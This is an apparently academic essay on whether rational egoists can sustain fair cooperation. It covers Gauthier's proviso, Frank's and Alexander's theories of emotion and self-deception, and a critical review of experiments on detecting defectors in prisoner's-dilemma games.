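The parable gives the master a good reason not to dismiss his overseers in return for a promise, but it doesn't yet give him a reason to free the slave. Slavery brings him 6 and fair cooperation would bring him 5, so a rational master who has understood the parable will keep the overseers.

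If the cost of overseers rose above 5, he would do better to free the slave and work with him fairly, because slavery leaves him with 10 minus that cost. He would then have a selfish reason to act as the proviso requires. But he would have the same reason if he had never heard of the proviso, and he would lose it if someone invented a cheaper way to guard slaves.

The parable also depends on the masters' being unable to bring force back. Suppose the master sends the overseers away but can recall them whenever he likes. If the former slave leaves, the master is left with 3, but he would get 6 by enslaving him again. Recalling the overseers is worthwhile if it costs less than 3, so the threat to do so is credible by Binmore's standard. The former slave can see this, so he will keep serving for 3 rather than go back to 1. People can therefore continue to follow terms they accepted under force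 after the force has stopped, if the stronger party is still able to use it.

Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and that it depends on ideologies, entrenched historical circumstances and differences in technology. This is a plausible description of slave societies. But a master who has better weapons need not care that his position depends on them. Instability is a disadvantage to him, as is having to pay overseers, but he may gain enough from coercion to accept it for his whole life.

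Deception and coercion can work together, because ideology can reduce the need for force. If the former slave wrongly believed that he could get only 2 by living on his own, he would stay and serve for 3 even if the overseers could never come back. Rosas similarly suggests in the Spanish article that deceit can reconcile people to an unequal share and that various forms of coercion can supplement the deceit. The slave may know exactly what his master intends and still be wrong about what he could achieve without him.

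The master's slaves cannot refuse to deal with him, and his other partners would not necessarily hold it against him how he treats his slaves. If a distant merchant is an egoist and the master has always paid her on time, she has no reason to boycott him for how he treats others.

In another argument for the proviso, Gauthier imagines an ideal actor who must choose principles without knowing which person in society she is. Lehning quotes his remark that she has "no interest in refraining from taking advantage" of other people. Her ignorance stops her from choosing principles that would allow it. If she thought she was equally likely to be master or slave, she would expect an average of 3.5 from slavery and 5.5 from fair cooperation, so she would choose cooperation.

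Gauthier needs this argument to match what real people have reason to choose when they know who they are. Here it doesn't, because the real master gets 6 from slavery and 5 from fair cooperation. Lehning raises a related worry about rights. Gauthier calls his theory morals by agreement, yet the parties start from the rights that the proviso protects without having agreed to them. Lehning suggests that they first agree on those rights. But a master would enter that negotiation with his overseers still in place. He would have to ignore the advantage they give him, or reason as if he might have been the slave. Either way he would give the slave's interests the same standing as his own, and his self-interest doesn't require that while he gains more from slavery.

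## Two views about emotion: honest signals and self-deception

Unlike a slave master with overseers, Bill needs to be believed, and his face may give him away to Rose, because people who lie often blush, stammer or look away without meaning to. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank and the biologist Richard Alexander each published a theory that relies on this fact, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions. Frank thought that people do better if they have honest feelings, because others can see what they feel. Alexander thought that natural selection favoured people who believe their own lies, because this makes the lies harder to detect.

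Rosas's argument depends on something like Frank's theory, because the fair-minded people he describes prosper only if they give signs that a calculating person cannot produce. If Alexander is right, a selfish person can give the same signs with complete sincerity.

### Why an egoist might want a conscience

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether the self-interested agent of economic models would want a conscience. He gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but gives a known blusher a great advantage wherever people need to trust each other.

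In what Frank calls *commitment problems*, people would gain by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do. An article on Frank's work from Cambridge University Press gives the example of one player who can invest money with another. Once the second player has the money, he would end up with more by sending nothing back. But the first player will not invest unless he expects a return, so a second player who is bound to send some back does better than one who is free to keep it all.

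The same is true of the cap exchange if Rose has to post first. Suppose cheating her would make Bill feel guilty enough to be like losing 0.4. Keeping both caps would then be worth 0.6 to him, and sending his own would be worth 2/3, so he would send it. If Rose can see this about him, she posts her cap, he sends his, and he ends up with 2/3 without ever feeling the guilt. If he weren't prone to guilt, he would have ended up with 1/3.

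Bill cannot get this benefit by resolving to feel guilty whenever it would be useful. Frank's *Passions within Reason*, first published in 1988, compares this to trying to be spontaneous on purpose. In many situations, someone who consciously pursues his own interest will fail to advance it.

Anger can bind people to threats in the same way. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that it drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose more than they could recover by doing so. A shopkeeper with a terrible temper may therefore be safer from robbers than a calm one. But a bad-tempered robber's threats are also more convincing, so emotions that make people keep their word do not always help cooperation. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank opens his book with a massacre from the Hatfield-McCoy feud, in which the killers' revenge was self-defeating.

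Frank also explains how emotions became visible. *The red‑beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes his account in two stages. Emotions such as guilt first helped people resist impulses and wait for larger benefits. These emotions happened to produce visible changes in the face, voice and posture, and other people learned what the changes meant. Natural selection then refined the changes as signals, which made the emotions useful even between people who would meet only once.

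### Self-control and commitment

Rosas reads Frank as saying that cooperation is rational and that emotion supplies the self-control it requires. This fits the first stage well. Suppose Bill and Rose expect to go on trading, and that each round deserves 0.9 of the weight of the one before. If cheating would end their cooperation, it gains Bill 1/3 now and loses him 3 in later rounds. But if, when tempted, he gives each round only 0.4 of the weight of the one before, the later loss feels like only 0.22, and he cheats. Guilt that feels like a loss of 0.12 would be enough to stop him and leave him better off, though a perfectly rational egoist would keep his word without it.

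In a single exchange, an egoist who already has Rose's cap does best to keep his own, however much he cares about the future, so guilt has to outweigh the whole 1/3. Bill benefited from his capacity for guilt earlier, when Rose decided to trust him. Frank and Rosas agree more than Rosas suggests. Both think that a clear-headed agent without guilt would cheat and that natural selection produced the emotion. If Bill's guilt is a concern to treat Rose fairly for its own sake, it is a social preference by Rosas's definition.

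Frank and Rosas still disagree about what an egoist would choose. Frank thinks the egoist would want a conscience if others could recognise it. Gauthier's advice is much the same, but it recommends a disposition rather than an emotion. Rosas thinks the egoist would foresee that he would gain more from deceit.

### Why some pretenders survive

Frank expects some cheats to survive. If every cheat were born with the letter D on his forehead, as Frank puts it in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, cheats could deal only with one another and would die out. But people have to spend time and effort finding out whom they are dealing with, and honest people will not always bother.

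Suppose an honest person can give up 1/6 to find a partner who is certainly honest. She gets 2/3 from the exchange, which leaves her with 1/2. If she doesn't check and trusts whoever comes along, she expects 2*r*/3, where *r* is the honest share of the population. This is more than 1/2 when *r* is above 3/4, so she then does better not to check.

| Share of honest people (*r*) | Honest person who checks | Honest person who does not | Pretender, if honest people check | Pretender, if they do not |
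|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 9/10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

When fewer than three quarters of the population are honest, honest people check and get 0.50, while pretenders can deal only with each other and get 0.33. Honest people therefore become more common. Once they exceed three quarters, they stop checking. If nine people in ten are honest, for example, a pretender gets 0.93 and an honest person only 0.60. Pretenders then multiply until checking is worthwhile again, so they persist at about a quarter of the population.

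Pretenders make honest people worse off even if the two never meet. When three quarters of the population is honest, honest people get an average payoff of 0.50 whether they check or not, 25 percent less than if everyone were honest. Frank argues that the more checking reduces payoffs, the more pretenders there can be. If checking reduced the payoff by 1/12 instead of 1/6, pretenders would make up only an eighth of the population.

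Frank's model also provides a reason, which Rosas lacked, for honest people to become less vigilant as cheats become rarer, namely that vigilance takes effort.

However, Frank's equilibrium assumes that an honest person can keep looking until she finds an honest partner. Suppose instead that she meets only one stranger, and that if she exposes him as a cheat, she just keeps her own cap. Checking then brings her 2/3 if he is honest and 1/3 if he isn't, minus the 1/6 that checking costs. When fewer than half the population are honest, she averages less than the 1/3 that a pretender gets from people who check. When more than half are honest, she does better not to check, and pretenders can exploit her. Honesty therefore dies out. If checking costs only 1/12, honest people settle at three quarters of the population, provided they start at more than one quarter. So the equilibrium needs either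 a choice of partners or a low enough cost of checking, and with only one potential partner it also needs enough honest people at the start.

### Can a cheat keep the blush?

Checking is useful only if cheats cannot give the same signs as honest people. Biologists call this the green-beard problem. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its bearers a visible feature, the ability to recognise it in others, and a tendency to treat those others well. Richard Dawkins later called the feature a green beard. A mutant that kept the beard but stopped helping would still receive help, and its descendants would replace the helpers.

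Koliofotis reports that Gardner and West criticize Frank's 1987 model for relying on a green beard. The model contains honest people with one kind of sign and dishonest people with another, but leaves out dishonest people who have the same sign as honest people. If it included them, they would drive honest people to extinction.

Frank defends his view by arguing that emotional expressions come from complicated mechanisms, so a cheat who had never felt guilt would be very unlikely to acquire a convincing blush through a lucky mutation. Heath and Rioux answered in 2018 that a cheat could instead descend from honest people, inherit their expressions, and lose only the willingness to cooperate.

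Koliofotis replies that the same emotion causes both the expression and the behaviour. A mutation that removed the sympathy would therefore remove the sympathetic look too. He calls this a "red beard", and says that the signs need only differ on average between people who have the emotion and people who don't. He also argues that selection would not remove the emotion, expression and behaviour together, because people who have the emotion do better than people who lack it.

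This is a good reply if cheating requires a change in the emotion itself, but it is weaker if something else can stop the emotion from leading to the act. Bill may feel real sympathy for Rose, show it, and still keep his cap because his rent is due. Koliofotis considers whether separate mechanisms might produce the expression and the behaviour, and argues that new mechanisms usually evolve from old ones, so the two probably share parts. Shared parts would make the expression and the behaviour harder to separate, but how much harder is an empirical question. He also accepts that one expression can go with several emotions, and that experiments have to establish which emotions have recognisable signs.

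People do respond to blushing. *Does seeing someone blush make us trust them more?* quotes the summary of a 2011 experiment in which 196 people played a computerised prisoner's dilemma against a virtual opponent. After the opponent defected in the second round, participants saw a photograph of her either blushing or not. In a later task they entrusted more money to the blushing opponent, and they thought her less likely to defect again. Because the opponent was not a real person, the experiment shows how people interpret a blush but cannot show whether they are right. It also suggests that people who blush after defecting may be trusted again even if they intend to repeat it.

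Even a real connection between signs and behaviour may be too weak to support Frank's argument. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), found that people predicted others' choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Gauthier's formula also allows this result.

The result would be damaging by Frank's own standard. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) recalls his proposal that economists may attribute unselfish tastes to people only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hamper people in competing for resources. If selfish people regularly earn more, a conscience fails this test, even though others can partly see that conscience.

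### Believing one's own deceit

Alexander agreed with Frank that deliberate deceivers often give themselves away. But in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he argued that natural selection had dealt with this by making people deceive themselves. He took the idea from Trivers, who later wrote a book about it.

According to the theory Rosas summarises, selection has shaped humans to advance their own reproductive interests, which inevitably conflict with other people's. Close relatives are perhaps an exception, because a gene can spread by making its bearers care about kin who carry the same gene. On this view, people are selfish towards everyone else. They try to get more than their partners out of every joint enterprise, and they cultivate a good reputation because others prefer to deal with people who have one. They make large sacrifices for strangers only by mistake or because somebody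 has manipulated them.

The philosopher Richard Joyce accuses Alexander of confusing the cause of a motive with its content. A motive such as parental love can be unselfish even if it evolved because it helped its owner's genes to spread. Rosas defends Alexander because Alexander accepts that genes can produce real concern for relatives and has a separate argument about strangers. Rosas thinks that argument is probably the strongest objection to the claim that human cooperation needs social preferences.

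The theory is easiest to understand from the deceiver's side. Suppose Bill sincerely believes that he will post his cap. He looks honest because, as far as he knows, he is. When Rose's cap arrives, he notices that the post office is a long walk away, that her cap is more faded than she said, and that she probably has others. He ends up keeping his own cap without ever deciding to cheat her.

Bill is therefore the person the red-beard explanation was supposed to rule out. He looks sincere without having to fake it, but he doesn't behave the way that look is supposed to signal. Frank's observers can find out whether someone's feelings are real, but they also need to know whether he will act on them when it matters.

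Self-deception also has a disadvantage, because someone who believes he is fair will sometimes keep his word when he could safely have broken it. Suppose half the population is honest, and a cheat who believes his own promises fools four honest people in ten instead of two. With the standard payoffs, this gains him an average of 0.067 per meeting. Each time he is needlessly honest, he loses 1/3. If that happens in more than a fifth of his meetings, he would do better to lie knowingly.

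To test whether sincere belief makes people that much more convincing, an experimenter would have to change what people believe about themselves and then measure whether strangers trust them more. Observing that people who think well of themselves are persuasive is not enough, because they may have good reason to think well of themselves.

Alexander would say that people dislike his theory because they have deceived themselves into thinking they are better than they are. But a person who really was fair would also dislike being called a hypocrite, so disliking the theory is not evidence for it. At most, Alexander shows that people's confidence in their own good motives is not strong evidence against it.

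Rosas thinks that if the theory were true, human cooperation would be a façade hiding a power struggle. He quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin: "Scratch an altruist and watch a hypocrite bleed". A referee for his Spanish article suggested that altruism might be secure even if it was only self-deception. Rosas replied that once people knew the truth, the hidden struggle would probably become open and ruthless.

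This depends on how often self-deceivers cheat. If they broke their word only one time in ten, an honest person who knew this would still gain by dealing with them, just as she would with egoists who cheat only in their last round.

### Is the theory circular?

Rosas's main objection is that Alexander's explanation of why people value fairness assumes that they already do. In Alexander's account, our ancestors were selfish but wanted fair partners. Since there were none, people could attract partners only by hiding their selfishness, and they hid it best if they did not know about it. Self-deception therefore evolved, and as part of it people came to praise altruism and condemn selfishness. But Rosas argues that if people already valued fairness when this process began, self-deception cannot explain why they value it. He accepts that the theory might still explain self-deception if something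 else explains the values.

Alexander could reply that the selfish ancestors in his account did not need to value fairness for its own sake. Rose wants a partner who will post his cap because such a partner is useful to her. This preference is enough to reward people who seem fair, and therefore to favour those who sincerely think they are. Self-deception could then explain why people believe that fairness is admirable in itself and that they are fair. The preference comes before self-deception and the belief comes after it, so there is no contradiction.

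Rosas can hardly reject the first step of this reply, because the egoists in his own account also want fair partners. His objection fails as a charge of logical contradiction.

It is still hard to explain how the process could start. If nobody outside the family had ever been fair, looking fair would not have predicted anything, and a sensible egoist would have ignored it. For the same reason, the egoists in Rosas's account don't fake concern for others. The ancestors in Alexander's account need some reason to think that a person who seems fair is more likely to keep an agreement.

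The exception for relatives may provide one. If people did care about their kin, they would have learned what a reliable partner looks like, and a stranger who showed the same signs could have benefited from their trust. Egoists also differ in how much they have to lose by cheating, so some would have been more reliable than others even without better motives.

But the signs would have kept their value only if people who gave them usually kept their word. Self-deceivers could meet this condition by behaving well in most of their dealings. If they usually cheated, they could keep finding victims only while enough other people gave the same signs sincerely.

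## How well sincere cooperators can be told from pretenders

Rose asks her neighbours about Bill, and they all say he keeps his word. This should reassure her only if a pretender would be less likely than a sincere cooperator to have such a good reputation. But a careful pretender keeps his word whenever someone might notice him breaking it, and her neighbours can report only what they noticed.

### What a good record can show

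Evidence helps distinguish two kinds of people only if one kind is more likely to produce it. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the *likelihood ratio*. If sincere cooperators and pretenders both cooperate whenever somebody is watching, the ratio is 1, and a hundred good reports leave Rose as unsure of Bill's motives as before. A clean record may still be enough for her to expect Bill to post his cap if the neighbours will see whether he does.

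Pretenders sometimes wrongly think no one is watching, so a long record of good conduct is some evidence of sincerity. Suppose a pretender makes this mistake and is seen cheating in one dealing out of ten. He has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten dealings without being seen to cheat, whereas a sincere person is certain to. If half of all strangers are sincere, ten good reports raise the chance that Bill is sincere from 50 to 74 per cent.

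Rose would learn more from something Bill did when he thought nobody could see him. A friend of hers might leave a purse where he will find it and watch from a window. If nine in ten sincere people would return the purse but only three in ten pretenders would, then the chance that Bill is sincere rises from 50 to 75 per cent when he returns it. But if half the pretenders suspect a test and return the purse for that reason, the chance rises only to 58 per cent. The test therefore depends on Bill believing he is alone, which people who live by deceit have good reason to doubt.

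She could also ask Bill for a sign of good faith. A promise alone is not enough, since he gives up nothing by making it. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* (2021) gives the orthodox game-theory argument that such signals are meaningless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player wants the other to expect cooperation, whatever he himself intends to do.

Making the sign hard for everyone to give would be worse than useless. With the standard payoffs, a pretender gains 2/3 when Rose believes him, and an honest person gains only 1/3. If giving the sign took 1/2 from everyone's payoff, honest people would not give it, and pretenders would still come out ahead. To keep out every pretender and no honest person, it would have to take more than 2/3 from pretenders and less than 1/3 from honest people. The emotional expressions Frank describes would meet this condition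 if he is right about them, because a person who feels sympathy shows it without effort.

### How far to trust someone who seems sincere

Suppose observers accept 80 per cent of sincere people as trustworthy and 40 per cent of pretenders. Among a hundred strangers of whom fifty are sincere, they accept forty sincere people and twenty pretenders, so an accepted partner is sincere with probability 2/3. If only twenty of the hundred are sincere, equally skilled observers accept sixteen sincere people and thirty-two pretenders, and the probability falls to 1/3.

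This is an application of *Bayes's rule* for revising a probability in light of evidence. The odds that a stranger is sincere, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds after the observer has judged him. Here the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so acceptance doubles the odds. With the standard payoffs, Rose gains by trusting someone only if he is more likely than not to cooperate. She should therefore trust the people she accepts in the first population and nobody in the second. In general, she gains by trusting the people she accepts only if more than one person in three in the population is sincere.

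Cooperation rates can differ greatly even between very similar games. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in what mutual cooperation paid. As that payment rose, the share of players who cooperated increased from 23 to 60 per cent. If an observer accepted 80 per cent of cooperators and 40 per cent of defectors, 37 per cent of the people she accepted would be cooperators in the game with the lowest payment, and 75 per cent in the game with the highest. The players' own estimates of the cooperation rate were close to the truth, so people may know fairly well how common defection is without knowing who will defect.

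Even where Rose does well to trust those who seem sincere, Bill may do even better by pretending. In the population that is half sincere, honest people who trust those they accept have an expected payoff of 0.40, and pretenders 0.47. With the standard payoffs, Gauthier's condition for honesty to be the better policy was that *p*/*q* exceed 1 + 1/*r*. His *p* is the chance that two honest people recognise each other. Experiments usually measure how often one person expects cooperation from someone who does cooperate, and seldom measure *p* itself.

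Call that the *hit rate*, *h*, and call the share of cheats whom people wrongly expect to cooperate the *false-acceptance rate*, *f*. If one honest person may trust another who does not trust her back, as Franssen allows, an honest person averages 1/3 + *h*/3 when she meets another. The condition for honesty to pay then becomes

*h*/*f* > 1 + 1/*r*.

So even when there are hardly any cheats, people must accept cooperators more than twice as often as they accept cheats. When half the population is honest, the ratio must be more than three to one.

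### Predictions after a conversation

Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment in 1993. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three strangers for half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. The game paid $3, $2, $1 or nothing, three times the standard payoffs. The students predicted one another's choices better than chance.

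This result was encouraging for Frank's theory, but it has several possible explanations. In *An Experiment on the Hypothesis of Involuntary Truth-Signalling in Bargaining*, Ockenfels and Selten (1998) point out that the students were much better at predicting defection than cooperation, and that some of them may have said they would defect. The experimenters did not report what the groups talked about. They added a large random amount to each payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done, which meant that people's choices had relatively little effect on what they earned. They paid nothing for correct predictions.

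Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five others in which people talked face to face and knew that a game would follow. Three of the five were their own, and the others were by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and Lawrence Reed and colleagues (2012). The 702 participants in the six experiments made 1,368 predictions. Sparks and colleagues left out people who had announced that they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Leaving them out deals with part of Ockenfels and Selten's complaint.

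They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that people predict cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that they predict it from a defector. An odds ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. The table gives the results of the four experiments whose original data they analysed, and the combined result for all six.

| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
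|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six experiments | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

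The combined result is better than chance, and the confidence interval suggests it is unlikely to be luck, but the effect is small. With an odds ratio of 2.19, if people expected cooperation from half of the defectors, they would expect it from 69 per cent of the cooperators.

The experiments' results also differ by more than chance would explain. The experiment that failed had the largest groups, and Frank had already suggested that people learn less about each other in larger groups. In the experiment with the highest accuracy, players were going to find out what their partners had done, so a cheat could not hope to stay hidden. This makes it a poor model of the Knave's opportunities. Without that experiment, the combined odds ratio falls to 1.99.

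There is only thin evidence that knowing a partner beforehand helps people predict whether that partner will cooperate. Brosig's acquainted participants predicted each other perfectly, but there were few of them. In the first of Sparks and colleagues' studies, acquainted players were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Chance accuracy is high when most people cooperate and most predict cooperation, because their predictions will usually be right even if they can't tell anyone apart.

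### Reading a partner or agreeing with one

*Altruists with Green Beards* offers another explanation of why people do better than chance at predicting who will cooperate. Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate if they expect the other person to. This makes their choices predictable even to someone who cannot read character.

In an experiment, half the pairs might get on well, promise to cooperate and do so, while the partners in the other pairs dislike each other and defect. If each person predicted that his partner would act as he did, every prediction would be correct, even though nobody had distinguished a trustworthy person from an untrustworthy one. If a charming pretender joined the experiment, every partner who got on with him would trust him and lose.

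People seem to base their predictions on their own choices. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports an experiment in which 177 of 204 predictions were that the partner would do what the participant had just done. The participants chose before they predicted, so some defectors may have told themselves afterwards that their partner was going to cheat anyway. Reed and colleagues asked for predictions first and still found that people did better than chance, which suggests that such excuses are not the whole explanation.

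If agreement between partners accounts for much of the accuracy, the experiments bear less on Gauthier's argument than they appear to. His argument requires that people can pick out those who would cheat a partner who trusted them. An experiment in which suspicious people defect against each other includes many defectors who are not pretenders, because they would have cooperated with a friendlier partner.

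### When nobody knows that a game is coming

Manson and colleagues studied what people learn about each other from ordinary conversation. In their study, "Small Talk Among Strangers," 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes before the researchers explained the game. Each student could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double. The payoffs were $9, $6, $3 and nothing, again a multiple of the standard ones.

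The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices. They also predicted how their partners had treated them, and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. Of 206 predictions, 109 were correct, when 108 would have been expected by chance. If the students had all ignored what they had seen and always predicted cooperation, they would have been right 136 times.

Other people then watched the conversations on video. Seventy of them learned what they had to judge only after the video ended, and they were right 228 times out of 409, when chance would have given 210. Thirty-five others knew about the game beforehand and were right 213 times out of 411, when chance would have given 207. Neither result is clearly better than chance. The first group's small advantage came entirely from viewers judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted and found only when they looked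 through the data.

Six people, counting partners and viewers, judged most of the choices, and they agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. They seem to have had no common idea of what a defector looks like, so they weren't all misled by the same sign.

The researchers also tested four gestures that the psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues had linked to selfish behaviour: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. In DeSteno's work, people who made more of these gestures shared less with a stranger, and people expected less from a robot that made them. In the small-talk experiment, the gestures predicted neither who would defect nor whom others suspected.

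Some things did predict whether students cooperated. Those who had grown up in wealthier areas cooperated more, and students in general cooperated more with attractive partners. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Cooperation therefore depended partly on the partner, and an observer who studied only the actor's face would have missed this. The students made poor use of these clues when predicting cooperation. In one of the four statistical models of their predictions, they even expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on that measure.

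People did worse here than in the experiments with announced games, even though defectors in those games had a reason to mislead them. Someone who knows about the game can ask the other person what she is going to do and watch how she answers. Manson and colleagues describe this as detecting liars rather than detecting defectors. Reed and colleagues found, for example, that people who smiled more as they promised to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than people who showed contempt. In small talk nobody makes a promise, so nobody can notice an insincere one.

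However, announcing the game cannot be the only thing that affects accuracy. DeSteno and colleagues did not announce theirs, and people who had talked face to face still predicted each other better than people who had exchanged messages by computer. In a 1997 Japanese experiment where the game was also unannounced, only generally trusting participants made accurate predictions.

### Judging by appearance

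In many experiments, observers see only a photograph or a short video. Sparks and colleagues cite several in which people judged cooperativeness or honesty from faces better than chance, but think accuracy is generally lower than in face-to-face meetings. A photograph contains no promise, and a person photographed for another purpose had no reason to look more honest than usual.

Manson and colleagues mention studies in which men with more masculine faces cooperated less. This sign is harder to fake than a smile, because a pretender cannot easily change his jaw. But if the connection is only a tendency, Rose would turn away many honest men for faces they cannot change either. She also could not learn from a man's face shape what he intends to do today.

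Appearances may even favour less cooperative people. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell divided students into groups of seven who sat in full view of each other. The students first played five games with partners they could not identify, which showed how willing each was to cooperate. Then they took turns choosing partners from the other group.

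The students tended to choose defectors as partners. In two rounds of the experiment, with 132 and 102 participants, students who had never cooperated had a 0.07 and 0.08 probability of being chosen by nobody, compared with 0.23 and 0.21 for the most cooperative. When the students could bid for partners, they bid more for the defectors. Myagkov and Orbell had expected the choices to be random, and they repeated the experiment because the result surprised them.

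The researchers conclude that defectors are better at deceiving than their victims are at seeing through them. They may be right, but the most cooperative category contained only 13 students in the first round and 14 in the second, and only about a quarter of the participants had cooperated even once in the first five games. With so few cooperators, a handful of shy or unpopular ones could make a large difference to the result. The result is still a problem for the view that honest people will come together if they can choose their partners freely, because these students could do so and chose poorly.

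### Lying for a better bargain

Psychologists studied whether people can recognise a lie for years before economists did. Usually they told someone to praise a person he disliked, or to criticise one he liked, and asked others to judge whether he meant it. A 1981 review by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues, which Ockenfels and Selten quote, found that most accuracy rates lay between 45 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Observers did best when they could hear the speaker and see his body but not his face, which counts against the theory that honest feelings show in the face. Most of what they learned from his speech was also available to people who read a transcript.

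People in such studies lied because an experimenter asked them to, so they had little to gain by it and perhaps nothing to feel guilty about. Ockenfels and Selten wanted to study people who chose to lie for money, so they had pairs of students bargain for up to ten minutes over how to split 30 German marks. Each student first rolled a die in private, and if it came up 1, 2 or 3, the experimenters would deduct costs of 12 marks from his share. A student with costs could ask for more than half on grounds of fairness, and a student without them could pretend to have them.

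Twelve of the twenty bargainers with costs said they had them, and so did twelve of the twenty-eight without costs. Across two sessions, 88 onlookers watched from the same lecture hall and guessed who had costs, with prizes for the best guessers. The onlookers were right 55.2 per cent of the time. The bargainers, who sat face to face, were right about each other 52.1 per cent of the time.

The onlookers' small success came from bargainers whose costs they could usually infer from the time taken and the result, not from faces or voices. In five pairs, one bargainer accepted less than half, and none of those five had costs. In another five pairs, the two agreed on equal shares within half a minute, and nine of those ten bargainers had no costs. When Ockenfels and Selten left out these fifteen bargainers, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

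They take this as a sign that the bargainers' behaviour actively misled the onlookers. But their figure leaves out the five people who accepted less than half and includes the five who got more. Four of the five who got more had no costs, and most onlookers thought that they did. Without those five, the accuracy rate in their data is about 48 per cent, close to chance. All the onlookers in a session also watched the same 24 people, so a few unusually convincing bargainers could lower everyone's score. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that bargainers give themselves away, but only weak evidence that people are worse than chance at judging them.

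Some individuals were very misleading. One man who truthfully said he had costs convinced only 7 per cent of the onlookers. Another had no costs and never claimed to have any, but he was the first to demand more than half. He got 19 of the 30 marks, and 93.5 per cent of the onlookers thought he had costs. Such errors also limit the value of asking other people about a stranger. If Bill's confident manner sways Rose's neighbours as it sways her, she gains little by consulting a dozen of them.

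True claims about costs were no more convincing than false ones. On average, 47 per cent of the onlookers believed a true claim and 55 per cent believed a false one. A defender of Frank could reply that bargainers expect each other to bluff, so they feel no guilt about it and don't blush. That seems a fair reply about bargaining over a price. It is harder to use in defence of Gauthier, because the people in his theory have to judge the character of others who feel no more guilt about cheating than bargainers feel about bluffing.

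### Promises on television

*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) notes that laboratory experiments are easy to criticise for using small sums and student participants. The British television show *Golden Balls* had neither problem. At the end of each episode, two contestants discussed what they would do, then secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

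*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines a game show whose jackpots averaged more than $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often for sums that would normally seem large but looked tiny beside others on the show. They were no more likely to cooperate when the other player could be expected to do so.

This counts against the idea that people look for a trustworthy partner and then treat that partner well. But the show's rules give contestants little reason to do this. A contestant who correctly foresees that the other will steal gets nothing, whatever she does. In the cap exchange, Rose can keep her own cap, so judging Bill accurately is more useful to her.

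Contestants' statements help predict whether they will cooperate. *Malleable Lies*, which also uses data from a high-stakes television game of this kind, sorts the statements by whether they are explicit and whether they are unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'm not a greedy person" only implies a promise. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. The proposed explanation is that people who mean to defect dislike lying, so they prefer words they can later interpret as true.

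Rose could use this by asking Bill to say outright that he will post his cap. An evasive answer would be a warning. A plain promise would be some evidence in his favour, and of the sort she needs, because a cheat who dislikes lying would find it harder to make than an honest person would.

Asking for a plain promise exposes only cheats who have some conscience about lying. A rational egoist will give the promise at once, unless he happens to find lying unpleasant. Smiles and signs of contempt may also give away only people with scruples. Most laboratory defectors are ordinary people who have such scruples but have decided to keep a few dollars. People's modest success in recognising them does not show that people would recognise the clear-headed egoists in Rosas's argument, who feel no embarrassment about cheating.

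### Are people readable enough for honesty to pay?

The rates below can be compared with the requirement that people accept cooperators more than twice as often as cheats. The rates for Manson and colleagues are derived from their counts of correct predictions. The rates for Sparks and colleagues assume that people wrongly trust half of the defectors. For Ockenfels and Selten, a "hit" is believing a true claim about costs.

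| Who judged | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners after small talk (Manson and colleagues) | 58% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Video viewers who were not forewarned (Manson and colleagues) | 58% | 48% | 1.2 |
| Video viewers who were forewarned (Manson and colleagues) | 52% | 49% | 1.1 |
| Partners who knew about the game (Sparks and colleagues, six experiments) | 69% | 50% | 1.4 |
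| Onlookers at a bargain (Ockenfels and Selten) | 47% | 55% | 0.9 |

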